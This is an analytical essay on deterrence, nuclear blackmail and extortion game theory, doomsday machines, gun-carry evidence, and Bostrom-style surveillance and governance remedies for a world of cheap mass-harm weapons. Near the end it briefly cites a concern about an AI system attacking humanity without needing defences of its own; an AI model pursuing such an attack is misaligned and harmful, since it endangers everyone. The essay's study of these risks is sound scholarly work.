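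The curse can also let one person block a plan that needs everyone to take part. If no holder is safe until all of them give up their weapons, one person who wrongly thinks disarmament is a bad idea can keep everyone armed.

Mistaken retaliation also becomes more likely as more people hold the capability. When an explosion may have been an accident and many bystanders are armed, the one most easily convinced that it was an attack decides whether to retaliate. Allies who share one weapon can guard against this by requiring several votes before they fire. A hundred people who each have their own weapon can agree to the same rule, but any one of them can still fire alone.

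## Threats to destroy everyone: blackmail and protection of the weak

Someone who has a weapon of mass harm can profit from it without using it, because other people will give up a lot to stop him. An extortionist can use this bargaining power to get money, and a poor or unpopular person can use it to make a government leave him alone. Both rely on other people's fear of the same act, so it is hard to give more people this protection without also giving them the power to extort.

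### The last bomb

Shortly after the first atomic explosion, some journalists wondered whether the atmosphere could stand only a limited number of them before a chain reaction destroyed it. Schelling recalls a proposal that somebody made at the time. If physicists could work out the critical number, *n*, governments could openly set off *n* − 1 bombs, and then nobody would dare to set off another. (The physics was wrong. Scientists at Los Alamos calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set the air alight.)

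Schelling tells the story to illustrate the tactic of leaving the other side to make the final decision. After *n* − 1 explosions nobody would have to retaliate, because the attacker's own bomb would kill him.

This would probably end deliberate nuclear war between governments that want to survive, but it would not end conventional war. An invader with tanks would have less to fear than before, since the defender could no longer use a small nuclear weapon against the advancing army without killing everybody. The plan also depends on estimating *n* exactly, because if the estimate were too high by one, the demonstration itself would end the world.

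It would also make every remaining bomb far more dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 bombs left, each with a one in a million chance of going off by accident in a given year. After the demonstration, what had been a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing a city or a stretch of countryside would become a 1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction, and humanity would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. A government with one bomb, or a thief who stole one, could do as much harm as a government with thousands.

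So the last bomb would make everyone a hostage, and Schelling thought hostages could keep the peace. He described a stable balance of terror as equivalent to a total exchange of all conceivable hostages. He also imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the old one left, so that no American government would attack. He thought such schemes were weak because nobody can be sure what the other side values. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may fail to reassure an enemy who suspects the king dislikes her.

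Scarry (2024), in *The Extortionist's Doctrine*, finds all this monstrous. She objects that Schelling noted that nuclear threats resemble extortion by gangs but did not conclude that governments should stop making them, and that he devised macabre ways of living with the weapons instead of working to get rid of them. The criticism is a little unfair to the story of the last bomb, which Schelling attributed to somebody else and did not recommend. But his hostage schemes assume that each side cares about the people it gives up as hostages. If billions of people held such weapons, some would care about nobody, so taking hostages would not deter them from threatening everyone else.

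### Machines that would end the world

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a more famous device of this kind. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an extract from his 1960 book on nuclear war, describes a machine that might cost $10 billion and whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets it off.

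Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, which he founded. A doomsday machine has the first four qualities but lacks the last two, because a coding error could set it off and nobody could stop it. Kahn accepted that it would give deterrence the best chance of working, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people too automatically. He thought most leaders would rather surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

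He also considered a more ambitious version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would then rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

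Kahn believed neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were fairly content with the world as it was. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union expected to get more without running excessive risks. Many private holders of such a weapon would not be held back by that kind of contentment.

Much later, Ellsberg argued in *Omnicide* that the United States and Russia had each built a doomsday machine without intending to. In a full nuclear war, smoke from hundreds of burning cities would block out sunlight for a decade or more and starve nearly everyone. Unlike Kahn's computer, these machines still need people to give the order, but both countries keep land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, so a false alarm could start such a war. Ellsberg considered two of these systems on alert against each other far more dangerous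 than one.

Kahn's machine solves a credibility problem that any human extortionist would have. Suppose a man with a device that could kill everyone demands $1,000. If his target refuses, he can either live without the $1,000 or die, and almost anybody would rather live. His threat is therefore not credible unless he uses one of the methods that Schelling and Ellsberg described for nuclear threats.

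A blackmailer can commit himself to his threat by connecting his device to a timer that only payment will stop, but he has to tell people about it in time. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which borrowed Kahn's idea of a doomsday machine, the Soviet leader installs the machine before announcing it, and it goes off without having deterred anyone. A blackmailer can also threaten only a small risk of destruction, which is more believable because people often accept small risks of death for money. Or he can act as if he doesn't mind dying. Sane people can easily imitate this, so the target will discount it but may not be able to dismiss it.

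Schelling stressed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Its success depends on whether the target believes it and what the target can do about it.

### When paying beats refusing

In December 1958 an elderly woman passed a note to a bank teller in New York. The note said she had a glass of acid and two men in the bank, she would throw the acid in his face, and somebody would get shot. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and about ninety customers behind her. He handed over $3,420. Outside, the woman dropped the bag, and when somebody tried to give it back, she ran away.

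Ellsberg opened his 1959 lecture on blackmail with this case. The teller can comply or resist, and the woman can then carry out her threat or drop it. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* assigns illustrative numbers to the teller's losses.

| | Teller resists | Teller complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman lets it drop** | 0 | 20 |
| **Woman carries out the threat** | 100 | 20 |

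If *p* is the teller's estimate of the chance that she will attack if he resists, resisting has an expected loss of 100*p*. Complying costs 20 for certain. He should therefore pay if *p* is more than 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this tipping point the critical risk, the same name he gave to the chance of enemy attack at which a state would rather strike first. For a demand that costs *D* and a threatened loss of *L*, it is

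critical risk = *D*/*L*.

The teller does better by paying even if he is almost 80 per cent sure that the woman is bluffing, so she does not have to convince him that she means it.

If the woman's glass contained something that would kill everyone, and the teller counted this as a loss of 100,000, the critical risk would fall to one in 5,000. Very few threats are so implausible that a careful person could put the chance below that.

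A large loss also makes threats to risk disaster easier to believe. With a critical risk of one in 5,000, an extortionist who can prove that he has connected his device to a lottery needs to threaten only a one in 4,000 chance of setting it off. That is well below a young American adult's chance of dying in an ordinary year, so he might carry out the threat to protect his reputation. But if a thousand people carried out such threats after a refusal, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 22 per cent.

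The teller's sum assumes that paying makes him safe, so the threat needs a believable promise to go with it. As Schelling notes, the police cannot bring spies or conspirators forward just by threatening to hunt them down, and must also promise immunity to those who come. If *r* is the chance that the extortionist attacks even after getting his money, paying is the better choice only when

*p* − *r* > *D*/*L*.

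With *D* = 20, *L* = 100 and *r* = 15 per cent, *p* would have to be more than 35 per cent. An extortionist therefore has to convince victims both that he might attack if they refuse and that he won't if they pay. Acting mad may make the threat more believable but the promise less so. Handing over the weapon in exchange for the money would normally make the promise convincing, but it gives little assurance when anyone can make another weapon within days.

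The record of nuclear states suggests that blackmail is harder than the simple game implies. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to get another state to change its behaviour or give something up, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get their way. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. Even when nuclear states threatened a state without nuclear weapons, they succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things, and using them to punish a refusal would also harm the state that used them.

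These rates may understate how well nuclear threats work, because a government that expects to give in may do so before anyone makes a formal threat, which leaves the closely matched cases in the data. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that nobody can predict the outcome of those crises in advance, but that nuclear superiority should help when a threat takes its target by surprise. (An earlier version, Downes and Glaser 2024, put the overall success rate of nuclear threats at 30 per cent.) Private extortionists could often surprise their targets. They would not have superiority over targets who held the same weapon, but holding it would do little to protect a target who could only respond by killing everyone.

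A failure rate of 70 or 80 per cent is also less reassuring when there are many blackmailers than when there are nine governments. A state whose nuclear threat fails loses prestige and may face sanctions, while somebody who sends an anonymous demand loses nothing if it fails and can send another.

### Many blackmailers

Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, expected the spread of nuclear weapons to make blackmail common. In a heavily armed world, a quarrel over fishing rights could lead to a nuclear explosion or two as a demonstration. An aggressor might not have to attack, since an ultimatum would force the other side to either give way or start a nuclear war. He thought if the price of a weapon fell to $100,000 (about a million dollars today), almost any fanatical member of the middle class could save up for one, and he expected "atomic extortionists" to be among the buyers.

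Several blackmailers can bankrupt a target even when each demand is worth meeting on its own. A government with 1,000 units to spend can meet fifty demands of 20 units each. If a hundred people make such demands, it has to refuse half of them, however much it fears the threats.

Incompatible demands are worse because no amount of money can satisfy them. Suppose one holder swears to destroy the world if a country legalizes abortion, and another swears to do so if it doesn't. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being sincere, the government runs a 1 per cent risk whatever it decides. With 100 independent disputes like this, the chance that at least one ends the world is about 63 per cent. Kahn's two criminal codes also made incompatible demands, and billions of people disagree about far more than two superpowers do.

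The holders would also have a reason to hurry. Kahn noted that whoever commits first and firmly leaves it to the other person to avoid the disaster. If the abortion opponent makes an irrevocable threat on Monday, the supporter has a good reason to back down on Tuesday. But if both commit on Monday before hearing from each other, neither can back down.

Paying one blackmailer can attract others. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of what makes threats profitable, notes that the effect of a decision on other people can matter as well as its effect on the two parties. Suppose each payment leads, on average, to *k* new demands of the same size, and that the target pays those too. The total cost of agreeing to the first demand is

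*D* + *kD* + *k*²*D* + … = *D*/(1 − *k*),

as long as *k* is below 1. With *D* = 20 and *L* = 100, the critical risk is 20 per cent if nobody else hears about the payment. It rises to 40 per cent if each payment attracts half a new demand, and to 100 per cent at four fifths of a new demand. Beyond that, a target who can survive the punishment should refuse even if the threat is certainly real. When *k* is 1 or more, the total cost has no limit.

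This is why governments and companies often announce that they never pay. The policy works on strategic blackmailers, who make threats only because they expect to profit, but not on sincere ones, who will carry out the threat whether or not anyone believes it. Sincere blackmailers may, for example, hate the target and prefer harming it to being paid.

Refusing threats also changes how likely they are to be real. Take the bank teller's numbers, and suppose that 1,000 people would like to make a threat, of whom one is sincere and 999 are bluffing. If they all make one, each threat has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, far below the critical risk of 20 per cent, so the target should refuse. Once the bluffers learn this, they stop making threats. Only the sincere blackmailer is left, and the target should pay. Once the bluffers learn that the target is paying, they start again. The balance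 point is four bluffers for every sincere blackmailer, because each threat then has a 20 per cent chance of being real.

If the threat is to kill everyone and the critical risk is one in 5,000, the balance point is 4,999 bluffers for every sincere blackmailer. A target would therefore do better to pay all 1,000 blackmailers than to refuse them all. Bluffers can profit even when very few blackmailers are sincere, because the target can't tell them apart.

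A target can escape this by making refusal irrevocable, for example through a law against paying ransoms, which would permanently deter bluffers. If a sincere blackmailer can destroy only a building, ending the trade may be worth losing an occasional building. If he can end civilization, the law must deter every such blackmailer, because a single failure could end it. Many people elsewhere would also press the target to pay, since they would die too. Kaplan's unit veto system depended on every state resisting threats of this kind, but he was thinking of weapons that let each state destroy another, so a state that refused risked mainly its own people.

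### Orwell's case for cheap weapons

All this suggests that spreading such a power would be a disaster. But people who lack it are at the mercy of those who have it, and some writers think that is the greater danger.

George Orwell published his classic essay on this question, *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), two months after Hiroshima. He argued that, with some exceptions, an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

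Orwell's main example is the flintlock musket, which was fairly effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere. He thought it made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and smugglers could carry it. Boers, Bulgarians, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, every advance favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over poor ones. By his count, five states could wage large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945.

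Orwell recalled that for a few months before the details of the atomic bomb came out, people had believed that almost anybody would soon be able to get one. He thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have returned the world to barbarism, but might also have ended national sovereignty and the centralized police state. Because the bomb was costly, he expected that two or three super-states would tacitly agree not to use it on each other, and would rule everybody else more securely than before.

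The first half of that forecast has held up well, since no nuclear state has used the bomb against another. The second half, that a costly weapon would make subject peoples helpless, was much less accurate. Dozens of colonies won independence in the following decades, and the United States lost a war in Vietnam to an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. One reason may be that nuclear states were so reluctant to use the bomb.

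Orwell's rule also depends on armed people having power roughly in proportion to their numbers. This holds for muskets because one man with a musket cannot overthrow a government and needs thousands of others to agree with him. A person who can destroy a city needs nobody's agreement. He can threaten to use his weapon to block a decision everyone else supports, so the people most willing to use such weapons have the most power.

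The best argument for giving everyone the power to destroy their whole community is that it can protect an unpopular minority better than democracy or rifles can. In a town of 10,000 that persecutes a group of 100, the group would still be outnumbered 99 to one if everybody had a rifle. If everybody had a weapon that could destroy the town, a single member of the group could deter the other 9,900 people, provided they believed the threat. But anyone else could make the same threat, including people who demand that the town persecute somebody.

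### Whether people keep their rights by being dangerous

The same disagreement came up in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses the risks of AI. The opening post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that a few governments should keep control of the most dangerous technology.

1. Advanced AI will make it possible to build cheap weapons of enormous power, and training such AI becomes cheaper every year.
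2. Defence cannot keep up against all of these weapons. Defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can pick the one they have neglected or release two pandemics at once.
3. Threats of mutual destruction can restrain a few holders, but they fail as the number grows.
4. Somebody therefore has to stop the spread before the weapons become cheap, and needs a lasting strategic advantage to do it. The writer expects the American and Chinese governments to take on this role.
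5. Most people would probably be all right. AI would make goods and labour so abundant that a few generous people at the top could give everyone a good life at little cost. Their ruthless colleagues could not stop them, because the generous ones would have terrible weapons too, much as North Korea's bombs protect it from the United States.

One reader replied with nearly the opposite argument.

1. People with power have an urge to dominate others as well as an urge to help them, and in many people the urge to dominate is much stronger.
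2. Rulers have exploited ordinary people whenever they could do so safely. Being economically useful is no protection, since a slave can mine diamonds and remain a slave.
3. Firearms changed this, because a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. Democracy rests on the power of ordinary people to threaten their rulers.
4. A handful of people will never be able to defeat the strongest powers, since biological weapons are slow and drones can stop other drones. But a handful of people can harm the strongest powers, and that is desirable.
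5. Cheap offence-dominant weapons are therefore a good thing, because without them the masses would face total subjugation.

The first writer replied mainly with history, arguing that ordinary people had always been somewhat dangerous to their rulers, and that democracy spread because the industrial revolution made ordinary people much more valuable. China had gunpowder from the ninth century and remained a monarchy for about another thousand years. Its successful peasant revolts, including the one that founded the Ming dynasty, produced new emperors. Canada and the European democracies have arguably been more stable than the United States, although their citizens own fewer guns.

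The Chinese example is weaker evidence than the revolts, since early gunpowder did not give every peasant a reliable musket. The revolts suggest that the power to overthrow a ruler does not by itself produce a government that respects its people. But the economic explanation also creates a problem for the first writer. If workers won their rights because rulers needed their labour, they would lose that protection once AI did most of the work, as the opening post expects. Ordinary people would then have to rely on the generosity of whoever was in charge.

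He conceded that he had given too little weight to powerful people who actively want bad outcomes. The reply's North Korea example is hard to answer on this point. The regime's bombs protect it from foreigners, while its citizens cannot threaten it in a comparable way. He answered that giving each North Korean a nuclear weapon would make the tyranny ineffective but leave everyone at the mercy of the most malicious or irrational person in the country.

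Much of the dispute depends on how much harm a small group can do. If the group can hurt a powerful state but not destroy it, the reply is close to Orwell's argument for the rifle, and rulers may have to treat people better. If the group can destroy everyone, including the people it claims to protect, the first writer is right that somebody will eventually do so. The opening post has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. It rejects mutual destruction among many people but relies on it among a few leaders to protect everybody else, so everyone's safety depends on those leaders staying sane and careful for as long as the arrangement lasts.

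Ordinary people can also threaten the powerful without killing anyone. Schelling mentions Japanese railway workers on strike who sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted 48 passenger and 144 freight trains. This left the final decision to the other side, since a driver could move only by running people over. The tactic works only when many people join in, and it would be much less effective against a government that no longer needed its people to run the trains.

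### What happens when more people carry guns

American gun laws offer a limited test of whether arming individuals makes them behave better. According to the Manhattan Institute, only five states gave people a right to carry concealed weapons at the start of the 1980s. Most states then adopted "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a permit to anyone who meets basic conditions. Since 2013, 29 states have dropped the permit requirement.

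Supporters of right-to-carry laws argued that they would deter criminals, because any passer-by might have a gun. Several early studies tended to support this, as Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the summary of their replication data, but most later work suggests the opposite. *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) examined 217 American cities. In those with an average population above 250,000, right-to-carry laws increased violent crime by 20 per cent. They also increased gun theft by 50 per cent and caused a 9 per cent fall in the share of violent crimes that the police solved.

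In *Guns in Public*, Parker summarizes the newest study, which she published in July 2026, on eleven states that dropped their permit requirements between 2015 and 2019. She compared monthly crime figures from police agencies in those states with figures from states that had not changed their laws.

| Outcome in the 12 months after adoption | Change |
|---|---|
| Violent crime | +7% |
| Assaults with a firearm | +12% |
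| Assaults with a firearm in public places | +15% |
| Assaults with other weapons | no significant change |
| Burglary, theft and other property crime | no effect found |

If the laws had deterred criminals, some kind of crime should have fallen. *Jumping the Gun* (2026) reports no sign of a fall in property crime that might offset the rise in violence. The increase was in assaults, which often grow out of quarrels, and it began after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks people who already owned guns started carrying them more. National surveys suggest that the number of people who carried a concealed gun rose from about 9 million in 2015 to 16 million in 2019.

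The states Parker studied are less urban than average and have less gun violence, and she followed them for only a year. Other researchers dispute some of the proposed causes. In *Lott-Moody paper*, the Buckeye Firearms Association, a gun-rights group, summarizes a rival analysis that reports no link between carry permits and either gun theft or police effectiveness. Donohue, Cai and colleagues still consider gun theft a likely cause in *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?* (2025), the published version of their study, but they call the evidence on unsolved crimes more tentative.

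In RAND's reviews, the evidence that shall-issue concealed-carry laws increase violent crime has grown stronger. *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) found only limited evidence of an increase and rated the evidence on homicide as inconclusive. By 2023, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* described growing research suggesting that these laws had the opposite of their intended effect. The military website We Are The Mighty reports that RAND now rates the evidence that they increase homicide and violent crime as "supportive", its strongest grade.

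The best evidence on handguns in the United States is against the idea that having more armed people in public reduces violence. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which everyone has a weapon of mass destruction, because some differences between guns and such weapons would make violence more likely in that world and others would make it less likely.

Most importantly, few people carry guns. The sixteen million who do are about 6 per cent of American adults, and not all of them carry every day. A robber who would lose ten times what he stood to gain is deterred only if the chance of meeting an armed victim is above 9 per cent, so a 6 per cent chance would not stop him. He might be deterred if everybody were armed. A gun also gives its owner little second-strike capability. A weapon that retaliated automatically after its owner's death would deter calculating criminals much better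 than a pistol.

Other differences make the gun figures look too optimistic. American criminals still face police and courts, which an attack that destroyed a city could wipe out along with the victims. Gun violence also leaves nearly everyone alive to change the law afterwards. And deterrence does not stop people from turning a weapon on themselves. RAND (2026) reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined, although Alaska and Colorado have many more suicides than states with similar levels of ownership. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that having a weapon within reach matters in a moment of despair. Unlike most gun suicides, a suicide with a weapon of mass destruction would also kill the neighbours.

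## What can replace retaliation

The threat of retaliation changes only one thing, a holder's wish to attack. People can also make a world of many holders safer by reducing the number of holders, by stopping more attacks before they succeed, or by limiting the damage. A rough formula puts these together:

expected damage per year = number of holders × chance that each tries to attack × chance that nobody stops the attempt × damage per attack

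Suppose there are a million holders, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year. If the police stop half the attempts and each successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 500,000 deaths a year. Halving the number of holders, the chance that each attempts an attack, the share of attempts that succeed, or the deaths per successful attack would halve the toll.

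| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a technology | Number of holders | Somebody else may develop it |
| Restricting materials or knowledge | Number of holders | Gets harder as the weapon gets cheaper |
| Changing people's preferences | Wish to attack | A few attackers remain |
| Preventive policing | Chance of being stopped | The police may abuse their power |
| Global governance | States' wish to attack, and their willingness to police | A bad world government may be permanent |
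| Defence | Damage, and chance that an attack works | Some weapons may have no defence |

### Giving up technologies and changing what people want

Bostrom (2019), who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, considers four routes to safety: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two can help but hold limited promise.

Giving up particular technologies is more sensible than stopping all technological development, which is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. The benefit of slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk.

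Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order in which they invent it matters. A vaccine that arrives five years before the germ is much more useful than one that arrives five years after it. Bostrom therefore recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This provides more time to prepare, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection once both kinds of technology are mature.

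Making people less willing to attack may do little to protect civilization. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people still willing to attack, would reduce the risk from very accessible weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to ruin civilization. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, and that 8,000 people are willing to attack. Cutting them to 4,000 saves civilization only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a chance of about 7.5 per cent. Expected deaths might fall by half, but the chance of ruin would fall only slightly. The same is true of any other measure that only halves the number of attacks.

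Changing preferences works better while few people can use the weapon. If a new germ can be made only in a certain kind of laboratory, screening staff there could keep it away from most dangerous people for several years.

### Stopping people before they act

Police usually arrest people after a crime, which is too late if the crime destroys a city. Bostrom argues that some weapons would require preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack.

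Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes an extreme version of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity and passes what it finds to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

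Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Staffing would also be manageable. If the software raised one false alarm per person per year and each took an officer five minutes to check, about 230,000 officers would need to be on duty each day.

Such a system might reduce the risk more than changing preferences can. In the example with 8,000 willing attackers, stopping 99.9 per cent of them would leave eight successful attacks and cut the chance of ruin from about 98 to 23 per cent. But if a single attack could kill everyone, the police would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 11,500 to give humanity an even chance of surviving all 8,000.

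A cheaper alternative is to lock up people who seem dangerous. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even a test that catches every plotter would achieve that ratio only if it wrongly flagged no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

Waiting until such a weapon appears may not work, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits this creates a danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to turn the system on.

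### Could surveillance protect freedom?

One safeguard is what Bostrom calls structured transparency. Several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information they need. Suppose five bodies must all approve a search, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified search, 41 per cent of justified searches would be blocked. Allies who vote on whether to retaliate face the same trade-off between acting reliably and avoiding mistakes. The safeguard is also weaker if one political party can appoint the heads of all five bodies, because the bodies may then not be independent.

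Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system that detects catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where those are possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

His main reason for hope is that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm, though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of its targets. He doesn't propose any of them as a model, but he wants to know why they have been so much less harmful than the Stasi. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. Their designers usually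 put the regime's interests first, so there may be many better designs that nobody has tried.

This is encouraging about design, but the Stasi's victims suffered because it served a dictatorship, not because of a design flaw. Apple operates mostly under courts and elections, and it can't imprison anyone. A mathematical proof could show that software reveals only what its rules allow, but not that the next government will keep those rules.

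### Governments that refuse to cooperate

Policing inside each country doesn't stop governments from attacking each other, and one careless government can undermine the efforts of the rest. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers spread evenly across the world's population, and a country with 1 per cent of that population refuses to watch its citizens. If police elsewhere miss one attacker in 10,000, fewer than one attacker from those countries would be expected to succeed, but all 80 in the country that refused could.

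Bostrom therefore thinks some weapons would require both preventive policing and a global authority strong enough to impose it. The authority could also forbid states to use such weapons, and inspect states to check that they comply. One dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency might be enough to prevent devastation, even without a world government in the ordinary sense, however unattractive that dominance would be otherwise.

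Governments have been slow to cooperate even on obvious problems such as nuclear disarmament. They may find it easier to cooperate against private attackers, because none of them wants terrorists to have weapons that can cause mass harm. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants explore whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by others.

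Bostrom gives almost no detail on the drawbacks of strong governance because, he says, people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that if Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong government in an unfamiliar future, he should look equally hard for new disadvantages. Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, since he has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar and that heavy weapons need large support teams.

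One of Hanson's readers objected that someone who steals a bomb doesn't pay what it cost to build. The lack of a trend is also limited evidence about weapons that don't exist yet, but it does place the burden of proof on people who want to give governments drastic new powers now. Hanson borrows a lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". He worries that people can imagine extreme disasters to argue for a world government, such as a plague that kills everyone, or against one, such as a world government that enslaves everyone forever. He would rather make governments better at governing, so that people could get the benefits of strong government with fewer of its drawbacks.

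### When defence catches up

Good defences could make much of this policing unnecessary. How much depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. One measure of this balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If a successful invasion costs $3 million against $1 million of defences, the balance favours the defender by three to one.

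Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance can change when both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. Their simplest example is a computer system with ten hidden flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found and repaired. Suppose each side puts in enough effort to find *x* flaws, and the two search independently. The defender has then found a share *x*/10 of all flaws, so the attacker is left, on average, with

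*x*(1 − *x*/10) usable flaws.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search for flaws, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because they usually find different ones. Once each has found more than five, further effort helps the defender, because few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a long border that a larger one can fill.

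Four conditions are enough to produce the pattern: a fully defended point is safe, the defender can defend every point, the attacker has gaps to exploit until then, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, and the attacker fires ten missiles against ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, twenty get through, so more spending on both sides means more destruction.

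Partial defence becomes much less useful as the number of attackers grows. Suppose the defender has repaired five of the ten flaws. One attacker who finds a single flaw at random has an even chance of getting in. Twenty attackers searching independently will find, on average, about 4.4 of the five remaining flaws. If the defender has repaired all ten, the number of attackers no longer matters, so complete defence is especially valuable when many people can cause mass harm.

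Complete defence doesn't always require a separate countermeasure for every threat. A good mask or air filter can work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas no laboratory could prepare a vaccine for every possible germ. Nothing comparable protects people next to a nuclear explosion.

Defence can also discourage people who don't fear punishment. If an attack takes effort worth 5 to the attacker and success is worth 100, he will try when the chance of success is 50 per cent but not when it is 4 per cent, even if he doesn't mind dying. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then responds. The defender can invest in preventing break-ins or in ending them sooner. In one case, discouraging the attacker takes 2.58 units of investment when she can do both,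 and 3.40 when she can invest only in prevention.

Other recent work on cybersecurity is less hopeful. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the defender may start with an advantage that shrinks as she invests, because her AI defences give the attacker more to gain from attacking them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that scaling favours defenders only if they spend the money. Large technology companies probably will, but a small hospital may still be running old software when its attackers have the newest tools.

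### Has the balance ever changed much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. The rate at which people die in wars has shown almost no long-term trend since 1400, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The price of computing fell by a factor of about ten million after the 1970s, but hackers did not take over the world. Reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks did not noticeably increase. Tabarrok tentatively suggests this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land he takes, and a hacker must protect his own computer, so a technology that favours attack doesn't give either side a lasting advantage.

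O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that war deaths don't measure the balance. Strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage may also be enough to conquer another state permanently, as many states have done. The victor will later need defences of its own, but that does little to help the conquered.

The most destructive wars have also become deadlier. In the data Tabarrok uses, no war before 1600 killed more than one person in a thousand worldwide, but several have in each century since. One reader suggested that this is partly because regional wars merged into world wars. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's people but barely affected the world total. That is a good reason not to treat the trend as a measure of how much weapons have improved, but it doesn't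 make a worldwide war less dangerous.

O'Keefe is mainly concerned with an AI system that attacks humanity and may not need defences against its own weapons, for example because it doesn't breathe. Some human attackers don't need such defences either, because they intend to die. Tabarrok's invader, by contrast, must protect his conquests, so the record of wars between states gives little reassurance about attackers like these. A lone gunman can kill far more people in a minute with a rapid-firing rifle than with a musket, even if rifles have barely changed the balance between armies.

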